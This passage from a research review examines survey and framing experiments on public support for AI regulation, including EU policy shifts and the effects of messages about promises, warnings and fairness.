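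In Britain, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) found that political orientation shapes how people see AI. Both this and the seven-country result can be true, because people whose politics affect their hopes and fears about AI may still rank safety above innovation. Opposite patterns in different countries would also cancel out in a pooled analysis. Questions about incomes and ownership do not measure party loyalty, so the seven-country result cannot show how rival parties' supporters would answer once the parties had taken sides.

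Beliefs about AI itself divided people more. Respondents preferred safety more strongly if they saw AI as a risk rather than an opportunity, thought its consequences unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly. Lundgren and Tallberg call these perceptions an important mechanism behind the preference. But the evidence is correlational, so it cannot show that a campaign that made people more afraid of AI would strengthen their preference for safety.

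### Would people pay for safety?

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that AI policy is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand". Using the experiment's categories, they classify the EU's approach as safety-focused, public and international, and the US approach as innovation-focused, private and national. They then predict how often people would choose each of the eight possible designs. The EU-like design ranks first at 59% and the US-like design last at 41%. Predictions based on the American respondents' choices are almost the same, at 60% and 40%, so Lundgren and Tallberg argue that US policy does not match what the American public prefers.

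The purpose of the rule accounts for 17 points of that 20-point American gap, the choice between governments and firms for three, and the level of the rules for less than half a point. The claim therefore depends on what people meant when they picked the safety label.

The safety label had some advantages because it referred to protecting "people" against "AI harms", which identified the beneficiaries and implied that the harms were real. The innovation label referred to strengthening a technology, without mentioning patients, workers or shoppers who might benefit. Respondents may therefore have been weighing a concrete benefit against an abstract one. In Ehret's five-country experiment, which spelled out the economic effects, job creation made up for much of the damage done by an ethical fault.

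The proposals also had no stated downsides, such as slower growth, more expensive services or a later release date, and none aimed at both safety and innovation. Respondents who believe that safe products sell better could pick safety and expect innovation to follow. The answers therefore don't show which respondents would give up some growth for safety.

A conjoint experiment can measure willingness to pay if price is one of its features. Suppose the proposals had also varied in how much they added to a household's yearly bills, and every extra $10 had lowered a proposal's chances by two points. The 12-point preference for safety would then be worth about $60 a year. Because the proposals didn't include a price, the results don't show whether people would still prefer safety if it cost them $5 or $500.

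Other evidence on trade-offs is mixed. When Kuo and Gallego told Europeans that regulation could slow growth, support fell. But *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most registered voters in a US poll still preferred stricter rules when the question said that these might cede the lead in AI to China. The news site TechRound reports that British respondents also put fairness and safety ahead of economic gains or faster development in polling for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. These polls describe losses to the country as a whole, and a voter may accept a smaller lead over China more easily than a higher bill. Still, they make it unlikely that the preference for safety would disappear whenever a question mentioned a drawback.

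A government that puts innovation first is giving people their second choice. But the average respondent mildly supported innovation proposals too, so "misaligned" is too strong a word.

Some pairs in the experiment compared two rules that had the same author and level and differed only in their stated purpose. The results suggest that a government would win more support by calling a rule a safety measure than an innovation measure in Britain, Germany, the United States, South Africa and Brazil, and that the choice would matter little in China. But respondents may have taken the stated purpose as a promise about what the rule would do. If so, calling an unchanged rule a safety measure would win less support than the experiment implies.

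### Europe's turn to competitiveness

By the time of the experiment, the EU was already moving away from the model that Lundgren and Tallberg found closest to public opinion. In 2024 it had adopted the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and tightly controls others that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, argued at the time that a framework built on human rights would produce an AI industry that benefits everyone. A year later it published the AI Continent Action Plan, which promised data labs, support for start-ups and "gigafactories" (very large computing centres). *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), from the Netherlands-based research programme AlgoSoc, points out that the plan's 25 pages use the word "innovation" 62 times and mention fundamental rights only in connection with the AI Act.

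The Commission now argues that Europe needs productivity, competitiveness and control over its own technology, and that the AI Act must become simpler so that companies can apply it. It also dropped a planned directive that would have given citizens legal rights against harmful AI. A technology trade association argued more bluntly that consumers gain more from competition than from premature rules, which it said stifle innovation and keep out new firms. AlgoSoc also attributes the change of course to pressure from the Trump administration and large technology companies, and to France and Germany, which wanted a more business-friendly policy.

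The old policy and the new one are both presented as ways to bring prosperity, but they rest on different views of whether rules mostly add costs or build the trust that gets people to use AI. Parker (2025), of the Ada Lovelace Institute, takes the second view in *Great (public) expectations*, arguing that AI has to be "safe before sale" if the public is to have the confidence that widespread use requires. Polls can show whether the public is already sympathetic to the Commission's new argument, though they can't settle which view is right about the economics.

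In April 2025, as the Commission was changing course, AlgoSoc asked 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States which three aspects of life AI rules should protect. Human rights came first in all six countries. Economic well-being came second in Brazil, Japan, South Africa and the United States, while Danes and Dutch people put national security ahead of it. Technological innovation was also a fairly common choice in several countries, especially Japan, South Africa and the United States.

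The order of the answers suggests that people want rules to protect their livelihoods and care less about protecting innovation for its own sake. The Commission's argument may therefore do better if it talks about jobs and incomes than about gigafactories. For the same reason, "innovation" is a poor stand-in for growth in the seven-country experiment, and the results might have been closer if the alternative to safety had been "people's incomes". The wording of the AlgoSoc question favours rights and safety, though, because it asks what rules should protect, and most people think of innovation as something to encourage.

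The respondents also rated their agreement with six statements about regulation. They did not want companies to develop AI without government restrictions, and they wanted governments to decide which systems are safe. AlgoSoc reads this as opposition to the push for deregulation. But respondents also agreed that only high-risk systems need regulation, which is the principle behind the AI Act and leaves the Commission room to ease the rules for other systems. Many were ambivalent about the statements. The survey did not present the competitiveness argument to respondents, so it cannot show how many people that argument would persuade.

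### How worried and hopeful Germans come to support rules

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), a German study, gives some idea of the opinions the Commission's argument would have to change. It analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people, conducted in June 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. About 90% said there should be legal requirements for AI. The interviewers also asked whether the EU's planned rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough.

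The researchers used a Bayesian network, a map of which answers help to predict which others. Each question is a point on the map, and an arrow runs from one point to another when the first answer helps to predict the second directly. The "parents" of an answer are the points whose arrows lead to it, and the probability of any full set of answers is the product

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

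A computer program searched for the map of arrows between people's characteristics and opinions that best fitted the interviews, with a penalty for every added complication. If the only arrows into support for legal requirements came from a person's vote and their opinion of the EU's rules, for example, their age or income would not help predict their support once you knew those two answers. The researchers ruled out some arrows beforehand, such as one from an opinion about AI to a person's sex. The program repeated the search on 2,000 reshuffled versions of the data to see which arrows recurred.

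Opinions of the EU's rules turned out to be the best predictor of support for legal requirements.

| Opinion of the EU's planned rules | Share of respondents | Share of these who wanted legal requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 49% | 92% |
| Not strict enough | 32% | 93% |
| Too strict | 11% | 73% |
| Don't know | 8% | 88% |

Fear that AI will become uncontrollable strongly predicted what people thought of the EU's rules, but hardly predicted whether they wanted rules at all. The model's combined probabilities imply that about 91% of people who strongly share this fear support legal requirements, compared with 88% of those who strongly reject it. People who shared the fear tended to call the EU's plans too weak, while those who rejected it tended to call them appropriate. A safety message aimed at a public like this might do more to make people want stricter rules than to win new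 supporters for regulation.

Cremaschi and colleagues then separately analysed people who saw AI as a risk and people who saw it as an opportunity, including those who answered "both" in each group. In the risk group, support depended on both voting intention and opinion of the EU's rules. About 95% of left-leaning voters in this group wanted legal requirements, compared with 87% of right-leaning ones. In the opportunity group, support depended only on opinion of the rules. The researchers conclude that people worried about AI approach regulation more ideologically, while people hopeful about it judge the content of the policy.

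The evidence for this contrast is thin. Only about 150 people opposed legal requirements, and splitting them between two maps leaves few on each, so an arrow that appears on only one map may reflect chance. The study is also inconsistent about the opportunity-minded group. It describes their opinion of the EU's rules as the one influence on support, but also reports that no answer explained any of the variation in support. If the contrast is real, competitiveness arguments may persuade optimists by convincing them that particular rules are badly designed, while worried people will respond more to what their party says.

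The table is more useful to the Commission than the two maps. In 2023, one German in nine thought the EU's planned rules were too strict, and almost three times as many thought they were too weak. A successful competitiveness campaign would move people into the "too strict" row. If every German came to hold that view, support for legal requirements would fall from about 90% to 73%. This assumes that opinions of the rules cause the differences in support, which interviews from a single point in time cannot prove.

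## Messages that promise benefits from AI

Opponents of AI rules often talk only about the technology's benefits, such as new medicines, cleaner energy and better jobs. These promises work differently from the economic warnings that Kuo and Gallego tested, in which people read that a rule would slow growth. A claim that AI will help doctors spot diseases earlier, for example, contains no information about licensing. It will lower support for licensing only if readers conclude that a licence would delay the benefit, or if they become less afraid of AI and so see less need for protection. Supporters of rules can hope that readers will instead conclude that such a valuable technology should be governed well.

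### Cleaner buildings and power-hungry chatbots

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested promises and warnings about AI and energy. They recruited 2,142 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and registered their predictions in advance. A control group of 426 read nothing.

About 860 people read a positive text saying that AI might cut the energy used by American buildings by about 8% by 2050. Together with energy-efficiency policies and low-carbon power, it might cut energy use by 40% and carbon emissions by up to 90%. Another 860 or so read a negative text about the electricity that systems such as ChatGPT use. It said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland, and that new AI servers could push demand to the level of the Netherlands, Argentina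 or Sweden. Half of each group were told that the facts came from a scientific study, and half that they came from a news article. The wording was otherwise almost identical.

All participants then answered questions on a scale from −100 to +100. The table shows changes in points on that scale relative to the control group, adjusted for differences in age, education, trust in scientists and similar characteristics.

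| Question | Average in the control group | Change after the positive text | Change after the negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI affect the environment well or badly? | +8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental regulation? | +41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Should the government help pay for AI-enabled heating and cooling? | +6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Will you use AI chatbots more or less in the next six months? | +25.9 | −0.6 | −9.3 |

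Both texts changed beliefs about the environment a lot but support for regulation only a little. The published standard errors imply that answers to the regulation question had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 50 points, so each text moved the average by about a tenth of that. On average, people who read the positive text still leaned clearly towards stricter regulation, at about +37.

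The positive text's effect on support for regulation is also uncertain, because its margin of error, 5.6 points either way, is larger than the effect. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction of each effect, so they used a looser test that counts only changes in the predicted direction. On this test, the negative text's effect is statistically significant, but the positive text's narrowly misses significance. Their summary still lists lower support for regulation among the effects of positive messages, which the result doesn't establish. The gap of almost ten points between the two text groups is much more certain. The experiment therefore shows that opinion on regulation depended on which text people read, but it can't reliably show how much of the gap came from each text. One reason is that the control group was small, half the size of each of the others. Another is that the researchers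 had planned for effects of a fifth of a standard deviation, about twice what they found on this question.

The positive text had a much larger effect on support for the subsidy, raising it by 15 points. This is unsurprising, since the text was about saving energy in buildings and the subsidy was for equipment that does so. The negative text lowered support for the subsidy by six points after adjusting for people's characteristics, but without that adjustment the drop was less than four points and not significant. Good news about a technology may therefore do more to increase support for public spending on it than to reduce support for regulating it.

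It hardly mattered whether the source was a scientist or a journalist. The positive text lowered support for regulation by 6.0 points when it cited a news article and 2.5 when it cited a study. The negative text raised support by 3.3 points with the news article and 7.6 with the study. Chance could easily explain both differences. The source made a significant difference only to people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and with 14 outcomes and two texts, about one such result would be expected by chance. However, both versions of each text reported the same findings and neither source was obviously partisan, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the promise comes from an AI company or a party leader.

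Effects also spread beyond the subject of each text. The negative text worsened people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. The positive text did not improve those expectations, but it raised willingness to pay for a chatbot subscription by eight points, although chatbots are unrelated to heating. Brodeur and colleagues infer that the public groups very different technologies together as "AI". If so, a promise about one use may win some goodwill for others.

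They also relaxed their planned rule of dropping everyone who failed to name the study's two subjects, because the texts themselves influenced the answers. The original rule would have removed 111 more people and left most results about the same.

### A whole article or a single sentence

The environmental texts each made one argument, but a May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 Americans combined many arguments in each mock news article. The positive article had 426 words and covered more accurate diagnosis, personalized medical treatment, more efficient work, facial recognition for public safety and teaching adapted to each pupil. The researchers chose these subjects to match Americans' hopes that AI will make them healthier, happier and wealthier. The negative article described risks in the same areas, such as that pupils might never learn to write. A control group read only a short definition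 of AI.

On a seven-point scale, the positive article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 and the negative one lowered it by 0.67. The question closest to AI rules was how important it is for the federal government to regulate AI's development. The negative article raised that rating by 0.21. The positive article had no significant effect, though the researchers had predicted that it would lower the rating. The negative article also increased agreement by 0.31 that scientists should understand all the potential problems before releasing more AI applications, a view close to support for a pause. The positive article again made no difference.

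These comparisons are weaker because the survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on either article, while the control group had no article to read. Removing people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, because patient readers may differ from skimmers. If patient readers are warier of AI, their larger share in both article groups would make the negative article's effect look larger than it was and the positive article's effect look smaller.

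Much shorter messages have had smaller effects. In March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI for *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. Some then read one sentence that AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" message). Others read one sentence that it brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" message). The rest read both sentences or neither.

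Bingaman and colleagues asked about support for developing AI, for public funding of research and for banning AI altogether. They reverse-scored the question about a ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 to 4.

| Sentence | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| None | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

Neither sentence changed opinion significantly compared with showing no sentence. The only significant difference was the 0.18-point gap between the two sentences. The researchers published only the average of the three questions, so the sentences' effect on support for a ban is unclear. The gap on the ban question could be anywhere from zero, if the whole difference came from the other two questions, to about half a point on a five-point scale, if it all came from the ban question. On average, even people who had just read that AI could end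 humanity leaned slightly in favour of AI, scoring just above the neutral 2.

The images had no clear effect by themselves, but they mattered in combination with words. Support was highest, at 2.70, when people read the progress sentence next to images of the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri. It was lowest, at 2.22, when they read the Pandora sentence next to images of Skynet and Ultron, two murderous film AIs.

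The contrast between the article and the sentence fits Coppock's distinction between reminding people of a consideration and giving them a new one. Most Americans in 2020 already knew from films that machines might turn on their makers, and from advertisements that technology improves lives, but readers probably learned something new from an article describing many specific uses. But the article experiment also took place four years later, after ChatGPT had changed what people knew about AI, so length is only one possible explanation.

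### A politician promises jobs and growth

The largest randomised test of an economic promise is also the most useful for politics, because participants read the promise as part of a politician's speech. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the weeks before the 2024 US presidential election. Some read nothing. The others read an invented three-paragraph statement and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, so they took in more of it than they would of a campaign advertisement.

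In the optimistic statement, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs, economic growth and more interesting work, and pledged not to let "misplaced fears" stop progress. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced statement, the politician called the future uncertain, presented both sides and promised both kinds of policy.

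Among people shown no statement, 64% said that politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 and the balanced one raised it by 4.0. The optimistic statement had its largest effect in the United States, where the share fell by 5.7 points. The share fell by 2.4 points in Germany and rose by 0.4 in Italy, but neither change was significant. The researchers report no significant differences between the countries, so the American result may be partly due to chance.

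All of the fall in support for AI rules came from people who had earlier written something pessimistic about AI and jobs. The promise of benefits calmed worried people more than it encouraged hopeful ones. This helps anyone hoping to weaken support for the rules, because the message swayed people who had a reason to want them.

A wish for politicians to "intervene" is a poor measure of support for rules, since a politician who promotes AI is intervening too. Participants also chose the policies they favoured from a list of nine, which included two constraints on technology companies: stronger rules for AI and social media, and the break-up of the largest firms. Among the 10,877 people who said they had been paying attention, support for these constraints rose by 2.4 points after the optimistic growth message, even though the message made people slightly less likely to want politicians involved.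 Support for education and redistribution rose too, so perhaps any reading about AI prompts people to tick more boxes.

The promise's clearest political effect was to reduce activism. Battiston and colleagues offered all participants a choice of three Change.org petitions that matched the statements. The promise lowered the share willing to sign any petition by three percentage points, mostly by reducing support for the one to protect workers. It did not increase support for the pro-technology petition, which received only 12% of actual signatures.

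About two months later the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups. This is weak evidence that the promise's effect had faded. With about 750 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference is almost five points, so the researchers would probably have missed the effect even if it had lasted in full. They would have had a much better chance of detecting the pessimistic statement's 6.7-point effect if it had lasted.

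### Trusting AI and wanting rules for it

Promises of progress can also raise trust in AI. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, the German researchers Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) describe two experiments they ran in August 2025, in which they did not ask participants about rules. In the first, 862 people read an article about a study in which a chatbot had answered patients' questions better than doctors. One version stressed the benefits to society, and the other stressed uncertainty, harm and accountability. Trust in AI was 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale among readers of the progress version.

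That figure applies only to readers whose article described the chatbot in neutral terms. For readers told that it was warm and empathetic, or that it was precise and objective, the published estimates imply that progress framing barely changed trust (+0.03 and −0.05). The researchers think that these descriptions reassured people who had read about risks but were unnecessary for people who had read about progress. A promise of progress may therefore add little when people already have another reason to feel comfortable with a system.

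In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages that emphasised either progress or risk, then talked to a chatbot about a different subject. The framing did not directly change how they judged the chatbot, but it had a small indirect association with their judgements through fear. People who read the progress version were less afraid, and less frightened people trusted the chatbot more. Hope played no such role in either experiment. The researchers did not vary fear at random, so they can't be sure that it caused the change in trust. Still, this result and the American and European evidence that promises reassure worried people together suggest that an optimistic message works mainly by reducing fear.

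Neither experiment measured support for rules, and trust is a poor indicator of that support. People may trust a medicine because a regulator has approved it, and someone who trusts AI to answer a medical question may still want an outside body to test it. There was also no control group, so the 0.43 can't be attributed to the progress version alone.

Agreement with a promise about AI is a poor guide to support for AI rules. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed American voters statements by public figures without naming the speakers. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described enormous gains from faster scientific progress and higher productivity, 38% agreed and 18% disagreed. When the investor Marc Andreessen called AI perhaps the best thing our civilisation has created and its development a moral obligation, 32% agreed and 31%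 disagreed. More voters, 60%, agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI's builders to exercise moral discernment.

The survey came from the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against preemption, but the speakers chose their own words. The order of the results suggests that voters prefer specific benefits to praise of AI in general. People who like the benefits don't necessarily oppose rules. About 80% of respondents wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harms to children. Since 38% agreed with Altman, at least about 18% must hold both views, which is nearly half of those who agreed with him.

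### Are warnings stronger than promises?

Three of these experiments had a control group and a question about regulation or political intervention, and in each the warning had a larger effect than the promise. The table compares the effects, and its last column shows how much larger the warning's effect was, with a margin of error calculated from the published group sizes and standard errors. A minus sign in that column means the promise had the larger effect.

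| Experiment and question | Promise | Warning | Extra strength of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues: stricter environmental regulation (−100 to +100) | −4.2 | +5.4 | 1.2 ± 10 |
| Brodeur and colleagues: AI's effect on the environment (−100 to +100) | +20.5 | −29.4 | 8.9 ± 11 |
| Brodeur and colleagues: subsidies (−100 to +100) | +15.4 | −6.3 | −9.2 ± 10 |
| Mock news articles, 2024: developing AI (1 to 7) | +0.24 | −0.67 | 0.43 ± 0.25 |
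| Mock news articles, 2024: importance of regulation (1 to 7) | no significant effect | +0.21 | unknown |
| Battiston and colleagues: politicians should intervene (percentage points) | −2.6 | +6.7 | 4.1 ± 4 |
| Bingaman and colleagues: support for AI (0 to 4) | +0.09 | −0.09 | 0 ± 0.2 |

The margins of error are wide because a test of symmetry compares both messages with the same control group, so any chance variation in that group counts twice. In the environmental experiment, the two effects on regulation are about equal, but the data are also consistent with the warning having three times the effect of the promise. The effects of the one-sentence frames look symmetrical, but both are small enough to be due to chance. The articles had clearly unequal effects on views about AI development, subject to the reservation about participants who skimmed. In the three-country experiment, the imbalance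 is borderline significant.

A plausible explanation is that each message pushes opinion in its own direction and also brings to mind a subject that worries many people. In the three-country experiment, opposite pushes of about 4.7 points, plus a general rise of two points from thinking about AI at all, would produce the observed changes of −2.6 and +6.7 points. Support for constraints on technology companies rose after every kind of statement, which fits this explanation. A lack of room for support to fall does not explain the promise's weak effect, because 64% of the control group wanted intervention, so support had more room to fall than to rise.

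The balanced statement comes nearest to real politics, where people hear both sides. If good and bad news simply cancelled out, that statement would have raised demand for intervention by only the general two points, but it raised demand by four. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the rest of the evidence and gives campaigns little reason to expect promises to outweigh warnings. The result was milder in the one-sentence experiment, where people who read both sentences ended up close to those who read neither.

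The promise had a larger effect than the warning on support for subsidies, probably because its text closely matched the policy. Messages seem to work best when they bear directly on the question that follows. The environmental warning was a better match for the regulation question, because it was about the electricity that AI consumes and the question was about the environmental conduct of AI companies.

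### Cures, lower prices and higher incomes

The abundance framing that industry leaders favour promises cures, cheaper goods and higher incomes. No published experiment appears to have given a random group of people this whole message and then asked them about licensing, audits, mandatory standards, pauses or bans, though existing experiments cover parts of it.

The 2024 mock article included better health care among AI's benefits, and it did not lower support for federal regulation. But it also covered policing, schools and work, so dislike of facial recognition could have offset a strong effect of the medical promise. The politician's statement covered jobs and growth but included no figures and did not mention wages or prices. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues tested price cuts, but they studied labour-saving technology in a single firm, and the policies were mostly ways of helping workers.

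The environmental experiment is the nearest substitute for a test of abundance messages, because it set a specific, quantified benefit against a particular kind of rule for AI companies. It may understate the effect of abundance messages, because its benefit was distant and shared by everybody, whereas a cure for a parent's illness or a lower grocery bill is personal and would probably matter more to most people. It may also overstate the effect, because somebody who reads that AI reduces emissions has a direct reason to think environmental rules for AI are less necessary. A promise of cures gives no comparable reason to drop a safety test, and might even remind people that medicines have to pass one.

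The positive text also gave government much of the credit, since most of the promised savings depended on efficiency policies and low-carbon power. A reader could reasonably conclude that public policy makes AI beneficial, the opposite of what an opponent of rules would want to convey. An advertisement promising abundance from AI would be unlikely to mention the role of policy, and might lower support for rules more.

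The experiment's subject, AI and energy, also limits what it can show. In early 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. People who expect a nearby data centre to raise their electricity bill have a reason to doubt an optimistic text about AI and energy that may not apply to one about medicine.

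*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), an experiment registered in June 2026, will partly test how the promise of higher incomes affects support for AI rules. In it, 1,500 people each watch one of three short videos, which explain how technology can raise workers' productivity and wages, how it can replace workers, or an unrelated idea in economics. Support for regulating AI is among the main outcomes. The registry entry lists no results.

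With 500 people per video, the margin of error for the difference between two videos is about an eighth of a standard deviation. The environmental texts moved support for regulation by about a tenth of a standard deviation. If the wage video has an effect of that size, the experiment will fail to detect it about two times in three, unless combining several questions into one index makes the measurement more precise.

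## Messages about fairness, justice and corporate power

Fairness-first messages are about who will receive the cures and higher incomes promised from AI. A common claim is that large companies will keep the gains while poorer people suffer the harm. The most extensive published tests of such messages appear in the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The institute, a Washington non-profit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social problems, tested 32 short texts about AI on 7,867 American adults in three survey experiments.

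FrameWorks published the experiments in 2026 but dates them to between July 2022 and March 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period, in November 2022. FrameWorks also reports that focus groups in August 2023 helped it choose texts for the later experiments, so the last two may have taken place somewhat later. Either way, few respondents can have had much experience of AI chatbots, and today's public may react differently.

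### Fairness, rights, justice and a rigged system

The programme began with interviews for *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*, a partnership between the FrameWorks Institute and the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity. The institute concluded that people tend to see technology as useful and objective, and to blame individual wrongdoers when it does harm. People who think this way have little reason to want rules for a whole industry.

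The researchers wanted to replace that picture with one in which AI repeats the unfairness of the society that produced its data. In their policing example, arrest records contain more arrests in neighbourhoods that officers have patrolled more heavily, often Black ones. A program trained on those records predicts more crime there, and the police send more patrols, even if no officer or programmer meant to discriminate.

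Five of the texts put the fairness-first case most directly.

| Text | Principle | Complaint | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Everyone should have what they need to do well | Profit comes before the public interest, so AI keeps opportunities from some communities | Hold companies accountable, so that AI shares out opportunities fairly |
| Rights | Everyone has the same fundamental rights | Profit comes before the public interest, so AI ends up violating those rights | Hold companies accountable, so that AI protects rights |
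| Justice | Everyone deserves impartial and reasonable treatment | AI helps some communities and harms those that have long faced discrimination | Hold companies accountable, so that AI advances justice |
| Rigged system (the rich) | America should work for more than a few people | The wealthy control AI and its data, and use them to stay on top | Hold the wealthy accountable and regulate the use of data |
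| Rigged system (corporations) | People should come before profits | Big companies have a monopoly on AI and ignore the harm it does | Hold corporations accountable and regulate the use of data |

All five also told readers that Black, Brown and low-income communities suffer most. The fairness, rights and justice texts share most of their wording, so comparing them could show whether the choice of principle matters. But all three blame profit-seeking, so the experiments can't show how well an appeal to fairness would work without an attack on companies.

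Each respondent either read one text for at least 30 seconds or, in the control group, went straight to the questions. The questions covered rules that would cost companies a good deal. In the first experiment, people rated two compulsory independent audits of the data behind each AI product, federal approval of data before a company could use it, and a US Department of Artificial Intelligence. The second experiment kept the audits and added a right to sue over harmful AI, yearly checks for bias, and a new federal commission to regulate AI.

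A separate set of questions included one on something close to a pause. It asked how much people would support halting existing companies' use and development of AI until an independent body had assessed its ethical impact. FrameWorks lists only the question sets it changed between experiments, and this set is not listed for the second one, so people who read the fairness, rights and justice texts apparently answered this question too.

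### What changed after people read the texts

FrameWorks averaged the answers on each topic into a score from 0 to 100. Its graphs show "percent change" compared with the control group, which probably means points on that scale. In the table, "5%" marks effects that are statistically significant at the usual level, and "10%" marks those that are significant only at a looser level.

| Text | Statement that people rated | Change | Significance |
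|---|---|---|---|
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75 | None |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50 | 5% |
| AI amplifies bias | AI is unbiased | −3.99 | 5% |
| AI amplifies bias | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57 | 10% |
| People work on AI at every stage (two versions) | AI does not need humans | −4.42 and −6.23 | One at 5%, one at 10% |
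| "Garbage in, garbage out" (two versions) | AI is unbiased | −2.99 and −3.23 | See below |
| "Garbage in, garbage out" (two versions) | Biased AI, or biased generative AI, causes harm | +2.75 to +7.24 | See below |

The two "garbage in, garbage out" texts explained that AI trained on biased data gives biased results. Of their six effects, two were statistically significant at the 5% level and two more only at the 10% level.

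The comparison between the two "echo" texts is the most relevant to corporate power. One text said that society is biased and that AI repeats its biases. The other said that society is unbalanced, that "the powerful have lots of control", and that AI repeats their interests. The text about power had almost four times the effect of the text about bias.

The published results allow a rough check on whether chance could explain the 4.75-point gap between the two echo texts. The amplifier text's effect of 3.57 points was statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level, so it must lie between 1.64 and 1.96 standard errors from zero. (A standard error is the typical size of chance variation in an estimate.) That puts the standard error at about two points and the margin of error at about four. If respondents were evenly split, each group had about 222 people in the first experiment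 and about 225 in the other two, so a similar margin should apply to the gap if answers about generative AI vary as much as answers about biased AI. In that case, the gap is only just larger than chance would readily produce.

FrameWorks also ran many tests. By a rough count, the third experiment compared 14 texts with the control group on at least nine scores. If no text had any effect, about six of those 126 comparisons would still pass the 5% significance test by chance. The graphs show a selection of the results, covering only seven of the 32 texts, and FrameWorks presents them as the data that support its recommendations.

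FrameWorks also tested several texts about AI "amplifying" bias, including one that added the point about power. It published effects for only one version and did not say which. Evidence that adding power made the "amplifying" text more effective too would make the case for power framing much stronger.

The graphs don't show effects for the fairness, rights or "rigged system" texts. FrameWorks gives the justice text one sentence in the brief, reporting without figures that in the survey experiments it helped people see how biased AI harms communities of color and people on low incomes. This finding is about understanding, not support for AI rules, and someone can understand that a hiring program discriminates without wanting a federal commission.

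### The missing effect on policy

FrameWorks set out to build support for regulation and measured support for policies, but none of the graphs shows a change in support for any policy. FrameWorks would probably have published a clear rise, so the texts most likely had no effect large enough to detect.

A small effect remains possible. Brodeur and colleagues tested texts about AI and energy, which changed support for regulation by about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 225 people in each group, an experiment would detect an effect of that size less than one time in five. The averaged policy score could also hide opposite effects, for instance if a text raised support for audits but lowered support for a new government department.

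The FrameWorks Institute's guide for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (August 2026), lists "Increases support for regulation and oversight" among the benefits of framing AI as an issue of power. The guide contains no data. The closest support is in the institute's brief, which reports that a text about systems of power helped people think of solutions such as open data and better regulation of the industry.

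That finding comes from one-on-one Zoom interviews with 50 people in August 2024. The researchers asked them about AI, showed them texts and asked again. The study had no control group, so some people may have brought up regulation only because they had spent longer on the subject. One of the power texts also included a call for readers to "hold corporations accountable for their AI technologies", and another included a call for rights over data. People who then mentioned such remedies may have been repeating what they had just read.

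Interviews can show how people reason from a problem to a remedy, which a seven-point scale can't, but they can't establish that a message increases support across the public. FrameWorks already has data that could test its claim, because it gave the two "rigged system" texts to about 450 people and had a control group.

### A definition that calms fears of an AI takeover

The FrameWorks Institute advises campaigners to start by defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and then add that it has no human-like awareness or consciousness. In focus groups and interviews, some people had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. According to FrameWorks, hearing that AI is not conscious seemed to reassure them. FrameWorks counts this as a success because people who set aside "existential fears" can concentrate on how humans design and use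 AI today.

Most of the evidence for the reassurance comes from focus group discussions, with 36 participants in total. A pilot survey of 250 people tested five definitions, and 21% of respondents said that reading one had changed their understanding of AI. Everyone in the pilot read a definition, so it had no control group either.

The reassurance also rests on the doubtful inference that an AI without consciousness is safe. Some people fear AI because they imagine a conscious machine that wants power, and the definition addresses that fear. But a guided missile has no awareness and can still hit the wrong target. Safety researchers who worry about losing control of AI mainly care about what a system does and whether people can stop it, neither of which depends on consciousness.

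FrameWorks mentions a different drawback, that people may conclude a machine without human failings must be objective. It also found that the definition alone did not help people see that AI can be biased. A campaigner who used only the definition could therefore ease fears of a takeover without raising concern about bias, leaving the audience with less reason to want rules. In the German interviews that Cremaschi and colleagues analysed, people who feared uncontrollable AI were more likely to think the EU's planned rules too weak. If that fear helps to cause the opinion, easing it could weaken support for strict rules.

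The first FrameWorks experiment could have tested this directly. One group read only the definition with the sentence about consciousness, then answered the questions about audits, a federal department and a halt to AI development. FrameWorks has not published that group's policy results.

### Warnings about workers' losses

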